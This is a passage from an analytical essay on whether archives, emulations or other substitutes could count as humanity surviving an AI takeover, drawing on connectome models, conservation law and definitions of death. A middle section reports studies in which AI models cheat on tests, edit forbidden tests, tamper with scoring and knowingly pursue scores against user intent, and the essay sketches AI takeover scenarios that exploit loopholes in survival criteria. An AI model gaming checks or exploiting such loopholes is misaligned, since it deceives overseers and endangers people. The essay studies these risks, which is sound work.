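In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Brunton, Abe and colleagues showed that a simulated body's realistic walking proves little about the connectome attached to it. They attached a worm's 302-neuron connectome to a virtual fly body, connecting the body's sensors to the worm's sensory neurons at random. They then trained a separate network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly walked realistically, even though worms have no legs. They point out that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's connectome, because all the learning took place in the network that moved the legs.

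In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus says it is unclear whether Eon's fly is more accurate than a random network, since the company had not published details of how it built the fly. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the original model and is now Eon's head of engineering, agrees that it is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

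This criticism is much stronger for walking than for feeding, where Shiu and colleagues had already shown that shuffled wiring fails. The same problem could arise with people. An AI could train the software around a brain scan until the result walked and talked convincingly, even if the scan contributed almost nothing, and an inspector who watched only the behaviour wouldn't notice.

After the release of a connectome of a male fly's central nervous system, there were more demonstrations, including a video of a fly playing the video game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) concluded that, as of September 2026, nobody had uploaded a fly. He examined the demonstrations whose source he could find and concluded that most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained on a single track and could not play others.

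Mouse models are larger but have restored less. In 2025, a team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. Allen Institute's *One of world’s most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes the simulated cortex as being in a resting state, so it produced no behaviour. The team built it from general databases of cell types and connections, not from a map of one mouse. The simulation therefore shows that a computer can run a detailed model of that size, but it did not restore a particular mouse.

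*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a different kind of model, trained on recordings to predict how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to videos. It does not copy the neurons' wiring.

### Imitations of people

A behavioural simulation has to match only what a person says and does. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up. A true emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

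In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, Schons says that large language models are "in a sense" already brain simulators, because they replicate some human behaviour without using the brain's architecture. On that view, behavioural simulation is the most advanced substitute, but only because its standard is the easiest to meet.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) used language models to build agents that imitated about 1,000 real people, and compared each agent's answers with those of the person it imitated. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers also asked the participants the same questions again later. They could then score each agent relative to the person's own consistency:

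*score = share of the person's answers that the agent matches ÷ share that the person repeats*

If someone repeats 80% of their answers and their agent matches 60%, the agent's score is 60 ÷ 80, or 75%. This fairly allows for human inconsistency, since no agent should have to match a person's answers better than that person does.

Even a score of 100% would not show that the agent was a faithful copy. The person might change their answers only on questions they hardly care about, while the agent gets their religion wrong. An agent that knew only someone's age, country and politics could also do fairly well, because many survey answers are easy to guess from these. As with the fly's proboscis, a high score means little unless we know how well crude guessing would do. Questions about private memories would be a harder test because guesses are much less likely to be right.

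### Nobody left to check the copy

Zanichelli and colleagues say brain emulation has no standard criteria for judging whether a model is faithful. They call for tests that go beyond predicting neural activity, such as checking whether an emulation in a body behaves like the original and whether it responds the same way when researchers disturb particular neurons. They rated existing brain models on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them.

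| Substitute | Information kept | Restoration shown | Test of fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome archive | Inherited DNA | A bacterium, from synthetic DNA in an existing cell | Repeated reading of the sequence |
| Preserved brain | Physical structure, if preservation is good | No human brain | Tracing neurons and synapses under a microscope |
| Brain scan | Neurons and their connections, with little of the chemistry | Feeding and grooming circuits of a fly, in a model | Predictions checked against living flies, 91% correct |
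| Emulation | Whatever features of the brain the model includes | A virtual fly that feeds and grooms, with separately trained walking | No agreed standard |
| Behavioural simulation | What a person said or wrote | Answers to survey questions | Comparison with the person's own repeated answers |

The most informative tests of behaviour need a living original, or at least living members of the same species. Shiu and colleagues could check their model against other fruit flies, and Park and colleagues could ask their participants the same questions again. An AI that had killed everyone could do neither. It could compare a restored person with recordings and letters, but if it had also used those records to build the copy, a match would prove very little.

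Nobody has restored a whole human from any of these stores. An AI that called its archive restorable would therefore be making a prediction about technology that doesn't exist yet. A very capable AI might be right, since it may be able to do things that today's laboratories cannot. But if its survival criterion accepts restorable backups, the AI also benefits from predicting that restoration will work, because that prediction frees the resources that living people use.

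Even an honest AI could confidently and wrongly claim that the archive works. Several details are still in doubt, such as whether wiring alone holds memories and how much neuropeptides matter, and a slightly generous assumption about each could add up to that claim. Normally, a failed restoration would reveal the mistake, but nobody will discover it if the AI never tries to restore anyone.

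## Observed AI behaviour: meeting a criterion with a substitute

If the cost argument is right, AI systems should sometimes meet the literal wording of a criterion with something easier to produce than what people intended. They often do this, and researchers call it specification gaming or reward hacking. The best-documented cases come from video games, simulated evolution and computer programming, where a score makes the substitution easy to spot.

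*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes software that learned to play old Nintendo games from a short recording of a person playing. Using only the console's 2,048 bytes of memory, it found values that tended to rise during the recording, such as the score, and searched for button presses that would make them rise further. In Tetris, it completed no lines, and just before the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed pause and never resumed. Pausing prevented a loss, much as keeping a species only in storage would, by some definitions, prevent its extinction.

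Murphy never told the program to avoid losing; it was guided only by rising values. He suspected that a paused game looked like slight progress to the program because some of those values, such as the position in the music, kept advancing. He noticed this in another game, Bubble Bobble, where the program paused on its last life for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, then found a promising sequence of moves, resumed, and killed three monsters. Someone looking at the two paused screens could not have told which game would continue. An archive of people likewise looks the same whether or not its owner will ever open it.

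*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of stories from researchers, describes self-copying programs that gamed a test of how fast they reproduced. To prevent mutations from speeding up reproduction, Charles Ofria had his system test each mutant in a separate environment and delete any that copied itself faster than its parent. Reproduction rates held steady for a while and then rose. The programs had evolved to recognise the test environment, which always supplied the same inputs, and to stop copying themselves there. When Ofria varied the inputs, the programs evolved to use their speed-boosting abilities only some of the time, so some still passed the test. He solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each line of descent.

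Lehman and colleagues also describe an evolutionary program meant to repair faulty sorting software. It made the software return an empty list every time, which passed because nothing in an empty list is out of order. An AI could use the same logic to meet the criterion that all people are happy by leaving no people.

Neither Murphy's program nor simulated evolution represented what people wanted. Their behaviour shows how easily a search finds a substitute, but not what a system would do if it understood its instructions.

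### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

Language models understand instructions at least well enough to write software from them. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models cheat on programming tasks that they cannot pass honestly. The tasks came from two existing benchmarks, with the tests changed to contradict the written specification. For example, the specification might ask for a function that identifies prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. Models were instructed to follow the specification, so any program that passed every test violated the instructions.

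OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks drawn from large, realistic software projects when a single expected answer was wrong, and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems with one wrong answer. Some models edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that detected the impossible test and returned the answer needed to pass it, or changed how the program compared two values so that different values counted as equal. Changing the comparison resembles an AI widening its definition of "human" to include a stored copy.

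Stricter instructions reduced cheating much more on the short problems than on the large projects. When GPT-5 was asked only for a function that met the specification, it cheated on more than 85% of short problems with contradictory tests. When it was told to stop and explain any flawed test, the rate fell to 1%. OpenAI's o3 also cheated on more than 85% under the first prompt, and still cheated on 33% under the strictest wording. On the large projects, an explicit way to abandon the task and call for a human worked better than stricter wording for some models.

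| Model | Looser instructions | Strict instructions | Strict instructions, with an option to call for a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66% | 54% | 9% |
| o3 | Not reported | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% | A much smaller fall than for the OpenAI models |

*Cheating rates on large software projects with contradictory tests, from Zhong and colleagues.*

For an AI told to preserve humanity, the equivalent option would be to report that it cannot keep everyone alive within its limits and let people decide what to do. Without that option, an AI that must return a successful result may look for something else that counts as success.

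A weakness of this design, as Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheatBench*, is that contradictory tests can lead a model to make a repair that it openly discloses, which is hardly deception. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. Kimi K3 cheated in 83 of 120 attempts but clearly explained the conflict in 70 of those. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 and never clearly explained it. This difference would matter for human survival, because people might have time to stop an AI that announced it was about to count brain scans as survivors.

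Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in Ozer and Nti's experiment, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of attempts. The original instructions were ambiguous, because they asked for code that followed the specification but also said the task was accepted when all tests passed. After Ozer and Nti added a short statement that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in 280 attempts. This is the best evidence that better wording can prevent substitution, but it comes from very small tasks. The models in ImpossibleBench also had instructions to put the specification first, but several still cheated about half the time on large projects.

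### When honest work is possible

The cost argument concerns an AI that could keep people alive but chooses a substitute that takes fewer resources. Impossible tests don't quite reproduce this choice, because honest work can't pass them. Phan and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety, came closer by setting difficult tasks that looked possible and planting a way to cheat in each. In one, an AI agent had to design a protein as part of an assessment of its abilities, and a leftover log gave the location of a colleague's finished design. Opening the colleague's file counted as cheating, but finding the log did not.

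Across ten categories of task, overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Reminders not to cheat generally lowered the rates but did not reliably eliminate cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 had a perfect record in Ozer and Nti's experiment, but it cheated in 62% of attempts at mathematical research, where it could open a planted proof. A model's good behaviour on one kind of task therefore does not reliably predict its behaviour on another.

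It isn't clear whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) also reports that violations generally increased with successive releases, but warns that the rates depend on how many opportunities each task offers. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) compared how well programs did on tests the models could see and on hidden tests that combined the same features. They found the opposite pattern, with larger gaps for smaller models, though some of that gap may come from weaker programming rather than cheating.

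Deciding what counts as cheating can be difficult. *ProgramBench* (2026) gave models internet access while they rebuilt existing programs and told them not to cheat. A panel of nine AI judges flagged 20–36% of tasks for the three stronger models, mostly for looking up the original source code, but the judges disagreed on 40–57% of the tasks.

How evaluators treat cheating can also greatly change a model's measured ability. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time (METR, 2026). It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule. It is 71 hours if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating,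 and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. The effect would be larger under a survival criterion, because whether an AI's archive counts as survival could decide whether its record is a total failure or a complete success.

### Knowing what people meant

The objection to the literal-minded genie applies directly to language models because they learn words from the way people use them. Murphy's program had no representation of why people play Tetris, but a modern language model could explain why pausing the game misses the point of playing.

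An AI may understand an intention and still not pursue it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 sometimes tampered with the scoring of its tasks instead of solving them. After o3 made one plan to tamper in this way, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Telling o3 to solve a task in the intended way made almost no difference. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts.

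Ozer and Nti found the same gap between knowledge and behaviour in newer models. In 97% of the attempts that involved cheating, the model recognised in its reasoning that the test contradicted the specification. GPT-5.6 Sol turned down every shortcut in 200 hypothetical dilemmas, then cheated on most of the real tasks. In CheatBench, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at the colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next action.

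METR attributes this behaviour to reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high score in training, including cheating that the scoring fails to catch. On this account, the models cheated because they had learned to pursue the score, not because they misinterpreted their instructions, and they continued even when they could recognise that a high score no longer matched what the user wanted. An AI could likewise define human survival perfectly and still act on whatever measure of survival its training had rewarded.

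There are other explanations. METR says that o3 may have treated some tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions were part of the challenge, and on some tasks o3 reliably said that its cheating was what the user intended. Even the research scenario was contrived enough that the model could probably tell. METR also found cheating in only 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks, but more than 43 times as often on another, where o3 could see the entire scoring function.

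The evidence shows that AI systems meet a criterion with a substitute, sometimes knowingly, when they are under pressure to succeed at tasks that a program can check. It is much weaker evidence about an instruction to keep humans alive, because that instruction has no automatic scorer unless somebody builds one, and breaking it would mean killing people rather than faking a test result. In Ozer and Nti's dilemmas, the odds that a model would choose a shortcut were about twice as high when the shortcut involved faking a result or similar rule-breaking as when it involved harming others, although almost all of those choices came from models that had been told to imagine human impulses.

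The comparison would be closer if developers trained an AI against a measurable stand-in for survival, such as the number of people a database lists as preserved. METR also expects similar behaviour where people do the scoring, because an AI can learn to convince a judge instead of doing what the judge wants. An AI trained that way might put more effort into persuading people that humanity was safe than into keeping it safe.

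### An experiment on archived people

Coding tests can't show whether a model would accept archived or simulated people as a way of preserving humanity. Researchers could study this by comparing models' stated answers with their behaviour, as Ozer and Nti did for programming.

Researchers could begin by giving models the same takeover stories that a public survey would use and asking whether the AI in each story has preserved humanity. They could add versions in which the AI keeps only a disc of genomes or a few thousand living people. Comparing the models' answers with the public's would show whether models and people agree on what counts as preserving humanity.

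The same models would then manage a simulated settlement with a limited energy supply. They would be told to preserve the residents and produce as much steel as possible. An automatic counter would report how many residents were preserved, counting both living and archived ones. Archiving a resident would free energy for making steel.

The researchers could estimate *w*, the extra value a model places on residents being alive, by varying how much energy archiving saved and finding the saving at which the model began to archive them. In a true loophole, the model would archive residents for even the slightest saving.

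Comparing the two parts would show whether a model had misread the instruction or was seeking a score. If it said that an archive preserves humanity and then archived the residents, it would have misunderstood the instruction or defined humanity too broadly. If it said that an archive does not count but archived them anyway, it would be behaving like o3. The researchers could then add that only living residents count and see whether the archiving stopped. They should also run a version in which the model manages delivery vans instead of people, since a model that scrapped vans to get the required reading on a counter might still refuse to do the same to residents.

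Suspicion of being tested would not necessarily spoil the results, since Phan and colleagues found that agents that voiced such suspicions cheated no less than others. A bigger problem is that the residents of a simulated settlement are already computer programs, so a model could reasonably decide that archiving them hurts nobody. The researchers could tell the model that the residents were real, but a capable model might not believe this.

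## Cases from conservation and law: stored and bred substitutes under real survival rules

Conservation agencies decide whether a species still exists, and doctors and courts decide whether a person does. The rules they use are survival criteria already in practice, and they have had to apply several of them to substitutes such as hatchery fish, frozen seeds and frozen embryos. People who would gain from counting hatchery fish took that question to court.

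### Hatchery salmon

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 protects species that are in danger of extinction ("endangered") or likely to become so ("threatened"). The National Marine Fisheries Service applies it to Pacific salmon and to steelhead, a closely related fish. Wild populations have fallen sharply, and hatcheries replace some of the lost fish. The appeals court judge O'Scannlain (2009) explains in *Trout Unlimited v. Lohn* that hatchery staff kill returning females for their eggs, fertilise them with sperm from returning males, and later release the young into the river.

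A listing can restrict logging, building and water use. If hatchery fish counted in full, a productive hatchery could keep a population off the list while its river deteriorated. Earthjustice's *Federal Court Upholds Protection For California's Wild Steelhead Trout* reports that the Pacific Legal Foundation, which represented loggers and water users, argued that the agency must base listings simply on how many steelhead the hatcheries produced each year, and asked a court to remove five populations from the list. Earthjustice campaigned against the foundation's position, but court records show that builders and farmers made similar arguments.

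At first, the agency did not list most hatchery fish. Under a 1993 policy, it would list them only if they were "essential for recovery", for example because they carried much of the population's remaining genetic diversity. In 1998, it listed the naturally spawned coho salmon of the Oregon coast as threatened but left out nine hatchery stocks that it had assigned to the same population.

Hogan (2001), in *Alsea Valley Alliance v. Evans*, set this listing aside. The Act allows the agency to list a species, a subspecies or a "distinct population segment", but nothing smaller. Once the agency had put the wild and hatchery fish in one segment, it had to list all of them or none. Hogan objected to a rule that gave different legal protection to two "genetically identical coho salmon swimming side-by-side in the same stream". Hatchery fish may have made up as much as 87% of the coho spawning naturally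 there, and the agency already protected their wild-born young.

The agency had defined the population by ancestry and genes, but it wanted to protect fish that could live and breed without human help. A survival criterion can go wrong in the same way if it defines humans by their genomes or memories but is meant to exclude copies that fit that definition.

The agency's new policy (Federal Register, 2005) counts closely related hatchery fish as part of the population and includes them in any listing. But when assessing extinction risk, the agency considers them only "in the context of their contributions to conserving natural self-sustaining populations", so a hatchery improves a population's status only as far as it helps wild fish.

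The draft of this policy drew more than 27,000 comments. A few people argued that extinction means having no living representatives, so it shouldn't matter whether a fish came from a hatchery or a river. The agency replied that a population's chances of survival also depend on how well it reproduces, how widely it is spread and how diverse it is. Many others complained that the draft seemed to allow a population to count as safe even if all its fish were in hatcheries. The agency answered that this would not satisfy the purposes of the Act, and it rewrote the confusing sentence.

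There was also a practical reason to insist on wild fish. Agency scientists had found that few if any hatchery programmes had lasted more than several decades in isolation, and every programme they reviewed had needed at least occasional wild fish to keep going. They warned that relying on hatcheries means relying on "human actions that could cease at any time". An archive of people would depend even more heavily on its keeper, and there would be no wild population to restock it from.

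Conservationists led by Trout Unlimited sued, arguing that the agency should judge a population by its wild fish alone. Builders also sued, arguing that it should treat all the fish equally. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals rejected both claims in 2009. Judge O'Scannlain agreed that the Act's main goal is to preserve populations that can survive in the wild, but found the policy consistent with that goal. He relied on *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abolished that doctrine in 2024, so a court hearing a new challenge would have to decide for itself what the Act means.

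The ruling also let the agency reduce a population's protection partly because of substitutes. The agency had counted six hatchery stocks as part of the Upper Columbia River steelhead population, then moved the population from endangered to threatened, partly because of those stocks. The law automatically forbids killing endangered animals, but threatened ones get only the protection the agency chooses to give them. Wild steelhead had increased with help from the hatcheries, which supported the change. Legal Planet's *Time for NMFS to lead on hatcheries* (2009) called the wording about hatchery fish vague and said it pleased no one.

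An AI could exploit a similar clause. Suppose its criterion credited stored copies only for making living humanity safer. A good archive reduces the risk that humanity will disappear forever, so the AI could cite the archive as a reason to take more risks with living people.

### When the Red List counts stored seeds

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) publishes the Red List, the best-known system for classifying species by extinction risk. It covered 172,620 species by 2025 (Akcakaya, 2026, *Three decades of classifying threatened species*). IUCN (2001) defines a species as Extinct when there is "no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died", and as Extinct in the Wild when it survives only in captivity, in cultivation, or as a naturalised population well outside its past range.

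A species can be listed as Extinct even if its cells are frozen, because the definition is based on individuals and a frozen skin cell is only a piece of an animal that has died. A seed, by contrast, contains a whole plant embryo that may grow if watered. Until 2019, however, a plant that survived only in a seed bank could be classed as Extinct, while one that survived in a botanic garden could be Extinct in the Wild.

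In *Extinct, or 'just' extinct in the wild?*, Dalrymple (2019) describes how she and Thomas Abeli persuaded the IUCN to let plants and fungi that survive only as seeds or spores be classified as Extinct in the Wild rather than Extinct. The seeds or spores must be viable and adequately stored, and there must be effective protocols for growing them into individuals that can reproduce and for restoring the species to its habitat. Dalrymple expects assessors to struggle to decide what counts as adequate storage and whether recovery is feasible.

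| What remains of the species | Red List category |
|---|---|
| Animals or plants in captivity or cultivation only | Extinct in the Wild |
| Viable seeds or spores in adequate storage, with effective protocols | Extinct in the Wild |
| Seeds or spores without such protocols | Extinct |
| Frozen animal cells | Extinct |

The seed rule is a real survival criterion that accepts a restorable backup, so it is the best precedent for an AI that wanted to count a backup as survival. But the rule requires a restoration method that already works, and a prediction that somebody will invent one is not enough. No genome archive or brain scan could meet that requirement today. Even a species whose stored seeds do meet it is classified as Extinct in the Wild, the category next to Extinct.

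The Red List also has a test for living populations that depend on their keepers. Under the guidelines from IUCN (2024), animals are not wild if they would die out within ten years without intensive management, such as people supplying most of their food or giving most of them constant veterinary care. Patrols against poachers and protected areas don't disqualify a population, because they only counteract human threats. The guidelines exclude humans, but if the test applied to them, people living in shelters on food supplied by an AI would be classed as Extinct in the Wild while still alive.

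### The northern white rhinoceros

Only two northern white rhinos are left, a mother and daughter named Najin and Fatu, who live under guard in Kenya. The last male, Sudan, died in 2018, and neither female can carry a pregnancy. The Red List lists the subspecies as Critically Endangered and possibly extinct in the wild.

By 2025, an international project called BioRescue had used Fatu's eggs and frozen sperm from dead males to create more than 30 embryos, which it keeps in liquid nitrogen. It plans to have southern white rhinos carry them. In 2023, the team started a pregnancy with a southern white embryo, which showed that the transfer could work. The surrogate died of an unrelated infection about 70 days into the pregnancy. The first transfers of northern white embryos had not produced a calf by late 2025.

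Embryos are a harder case than skin cells because some people would call an embryo an individual. But the seed rule covers only plants and fungi, so the embryos probably wouldn't prevent a listing as Extinct if Najin and Fatu died now. If a southern white rhino later gave birth to a northern white calf, the IUCN would have to reverse the listing. That would be embarrassing, but less harmful than treating the embryos as survivors and finding out too late that none could develop.

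BioRescue would like a calf to be born while Najin and Fatu are alive, so that it can learn from them how northern white rhinos behave, because an embryo does not store that knowledge.

### Dire wolves and what makes a species the same

In April 2025, the American company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, which died out more than 10,000 years ago. Its scientists had read dire wolf DNA from a tooth and a skull, made 20 edits to 14 genes in the cells of grey wolves, and cloned the edited cells. Surrogate dogs then gave birth to three large, pale pups.

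The IUCN's canid specialists replied that the pups were neither dire wolves nor proxies for them. The IUCN defines a proxy as a substitute that resembles an extinct species closely enough to take over its role in nature. Colossal had said that grey wolves and dire wolves share about 99.5% of their DNA. In a genome of about 2.4 billion letters, the remaining 0.5% is some 12 million differences, so 20 edits could not have removed many of them. Beth Shapiro, the company's chief scientist, had defended calling the pups dire wolves by arguing that scientists can classify species by appearance, but she later described them as grey wolves with 20 edits.

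Doug Burgum, the US Interior Secretary, whose department protects most endangered land animals, welcomed the announcement. He suggested that de-extinction could become a basis for conservation, complained that species hardly ever leave the endangered list, and told his staff that people upset about losing a species now had a chance to bring it back. His remarks did not change the law. But if officials treat extinction as reversible, restrictions on logging or building become harder to justify, even if nobody has yet reversed an extinction. Similarly, if an AI predicted that it could revive its archive, restrictions on its own actions would become harder to justify.

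Whether anyone could bring a species back depends partly on what a species is. On one view, it is a kind, like gold. Anything with the right properties belongs to it, wherever it came from, so a perfect copy of a dire wolf would be a dire wolf. The biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued in the 1970s that a species is a lineage, a single line of descent with a beginning and an end. On this view, if the lineage ends and scientists later build identical animals from other stock, the new animals are a different species, just as an exact replica of a demolished church is a different church.

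Colossal's pups don't count as dire wolves on the lineage view because they come from grey wolves, and on the kind view they count only if the kind is defined by a few visible traits. Clones are harder to classify. According to Wikipedia, scientists can remove the nucleus from a living relative's egg and replace it with the nucleus of a preserved cell. In 2003, a Spanish team used this method to clone the Pyrenean ibex, a wild goat that had died out in 2000. The kid died within minutes because its lungs were malformed.

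On the kind view, a Pyrenean ibex existed for those minutes. Some defenders of the lineage view could say that the lineage had continued through frozen cells, because the kid's nuclear DNA came from the last ibex. Others could say that a lineage consists of living, reproducing animals, and that this one ended in 2000. The case for continuity is stronger for the northern white rhino embryos, because both parents of each embryo were northern whites and only the surrogate mother would belong to another subspecies.

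The dispute over whether a species is a kind or a lineage resembles the one over whether a person is a pattern or a body, but settling it would not protect anyone now alive. If an AI killed everyone and children were later grown from frozen human embryos, those children would belong to our species on the kind view. They would also belong to it on the lineage view if a lineage can continue through frozen embryos.

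### "Irreversible" and "permanent" death

Most US states base their legal definition of death on the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a 1981 model law. A person is dead after "irreversible cessation" either of circulation and breathing or of "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". The word "irreversible" raises the question of whether a patient has died if somebody could restart the heart. This is the question of whether a backup counts as survival, applied to one person.

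Hospitals have to decide what counts as irreversible when they recover organs from patients whose hearts have stopped. Doctors typically wait about five minutes before declaring death. At that point, resuscitation might still restart some hearts, so the loss of function is not always strictly irreversible. The neurologist James Bernat and others argue that it only has to be permanent, meaning that the heart will not restart by itself and nobody will restart it. A committee of the Uniform Law Commission, which wrote the model law on death, considered changing "irreversible" to "permanent" but suspended its work in 2023 because its members could not agree.

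The choice matters in a newer method of organ recovery. After doctors declare a patient dead, surgeons restart blood flow through the body to keep the organs healthy but block it to the brain. In 2021, the American College of Physicians called for a pause in the practice, arguing that restarting circulation contradicts the declaration that it had stopped irreversibly. Supporters reply that the procedure doesn't restore the patient, because the brain gets no blood.

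If death requires irreversible loss, people in an archive who could be restored are not yet dead. If it requires only permanent loss, meaning loss that will never be reversed, they are dead as soon as it is settled that nobody will restore them. Their survival then depends on the intentions of whoever holds the file.

In a hospital, "permanent" loss of function is an acceptable standard mainly because the patient or the family has refused resuscitation. If a doctor stopped anyone from reviving a patient who wanted to be revived, the loss would be just as permanent, but most people would call it killing. An AI that keeps people in storage against their will is acting like that doctor.

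Cryonics companies in the United States begin freezing a customer only after a doctor has declared death. The law then treats the customer as human remains, usually as a body donated to science, even if the brain is well preserved. An AI that took its survival criterion from present American law could not count the people it kept frozen as living.

### Frozen embryos in Alabama

In 2020, a patient at a hospital in Mobile, Alabama, wandered into a fertility clinic's storage room, picked up several frozen embryos and dropped them. The parents sued under an 1872 state law that lets parents claim damages for the wrongful death of a minor child. In February 2024, the Alabama Supreme Court ruled in *LePage v. Center for Reproductive Medicine* that this law covers all unborn children, including embryos kept frozen outside the womb.

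Several clinics stopped offering in vitro fertilisation because staff could now be liable for embryos that died in routine treatment. Less than three weeks after the ruling, the legislature passed a law that protects clinics and patients from lawsuits and prosecution over damage to embryos. The law did not say whether an embryo is a child, and it left the court's broad definition in place.

The court was applying a wrongful death law, under which each child's death gives the parents a separate claim, and the survival of other children is no defense. The ruling therefore doesn't support using stored embryos as substitutes for people who die, even if each embryo counts as a living child. By most estimates, American clinics store more than a million embryos, so an AI that counted them this way could report a population larger than Montana's with no one else alive.

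A survival criterion that requires at least *N* humans to exist allows one member of the category to replace another. Counting more kinds of beings as human therefore only makes each living person less necessary for meeting the criterion, whereas extending a law against killing to more beings protects them without reducing protection for those already covered.

### Where the analogies fail

Conservation law protects species or populations, and it protects individuals mostly as a way to protect those groups. A hatchery kills the females it breeds from, and if enough of the young survive, the population is no worse off. A human survival criterion based on the same principle would let an AI take eggs and sperm from everyone, kill the donors and raise their children. The strictest rule for salmon requires self-sustaining natural populations, but it doesn't specify which fish must be in them.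 A similar rule for humans could help specify how humanity should live, but it would have to be combined with a rule about the people alive now. The laws on death and wrongful death protect individuals, though they don't require that the species continue.

These rules also divide among several parties the roles that an AI applying its own survival criterion would combine. The Fisheries Service, which counted the fish, had no goal of its own that an empty river would have served. Most of the pressure to count hatchery fish came from outside groups, which had to argue their case in public before judges who gained nothing from the answer. The AI would be the party that stands to gain from counting substitutes, and it would also do the counting and interpret the rule.

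There was also time to improve the salmon rules while wild salmon could still benefit. In the 16 years between the 1993 policy and the ruling in *Trout Unlimited v. Lohn*, one court struck down a listing, thousands of people commented on the replacement policy, and the agency rewrote a sentence that readers had found dangerous. If an AI found a similar gap in its criterion and acted on it, the people who might have corrected the wording would be dead or exist only as stored copies.

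## Continuity clauses tested case by case

People have to find a survival criterion's faults on paper, before an AI acts on it. The closest precedents come from writers who estimate how likely AI is to kill everyone, because they have had to define "kill" and "everyone".

### Published definitions of death and extinction

Greenblatt gives the most detailed definitions, in two footnotes to *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He counts an upload as death only if the person neither consented nor would accept it on reflection. Someone who would object only because of how the AI treated them afterwards still counts as objecting. He also counts it as death when an AI alters a living person without informed consent, if the person would consider the change about as bad as dying or if it makes them an extremely different person. His example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to make them approve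 of it.

Greenblatt counts it as extinction if every human in the universe is dead in this sense within 300 years of an AI takeover, and because of it. He ignores any humans whom the AI later simulates or creates without a causal link to people now living. He also doesn't count it as extinction if well-informed humans decide to die out, or to turn themselves into something very inhuman.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a much simpler test, under which humanity is extinct when no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain. A catastrophe that kills billions but leaves survivors does not meet this test, and one that leaves the survivors unable to reproduce meets it only when the last of them dies. They acknowledge that some analysts let successors carry on humanity's future, but say that such an assessment would first need to define continuity. They don't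 offer a definition.

A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* defines killing more narrowly. The definition excludes cases in which the AI preserves everyone's brains and revives the people later, and cases in which everyone lives a normal lifespan but human civilisation then ends. On this definition, the commenter first estimated a 50% chance that a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, and later lowered the estimate to about 20%.

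| What the AI does | Greenblatt | Sienicki and Sienicki | Commenter on Soares's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads everyone against their considered wishes | Extinction | Extinction | Not covered |
| Uploads everyone with their consent | Not extinction | Extinction | Not covered |
| Preserves everyone's brains and later revives the people | Not covered | Depends on whether preserved people are "living" | Nobody killed |
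| Lets everyone live out their lives but prevents any births | Extinction, if the last person dies within 300 years | Extinction, when the last person dies | Nobody killed |

These definitions were good enough for forecasting, where unclear cases matter little. Greenblatt says in the comments on his post that counting every upload without informed consent as death would make little difference to his numbers. But an AI trying to save resources will look for the cases that a forecaster can ignore. For instance, the limit of 300 years is reasonable in a forecast, but in an AI's instructions it would set a date after which the death of the last human would no longer count.

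Soares is stricter about revival than the commenter. He groups restoration by aliens with other "exotic afterlives" and sees no need to mention it when he warns that AI will kill everyone. He points out that most people say they believe in an afterlife, yet they warn their friends about lethal dangers without adding that death may not be the end. An AI's survival criterion should likewise ignore anything that might happen after a person dies.

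### Seven clauses and six cases

Seven continuity clauses cover the main ideas in these definitions and in the rules for salmon, seeds and patients:

1. **Living biology.** Only a living organism of the species *Homo sapiens* counts as a human.
2. **Each person.** The AI must not kill anyone or take away what anyone needs to stay alive, whatever happens to other people.
3. **No gap.** At every moment from now on, at least *N* people are living.
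4. **Descent.** Everyone who counts later must descend from, or be a continuation of, someone alive now.
5. **Active existence.** A person counts only while the processes that let them think are running.
6. **Consent.** The AI must not copy or move a person's mind to another substrate (the material a mind runs on) without that person's informed consent.
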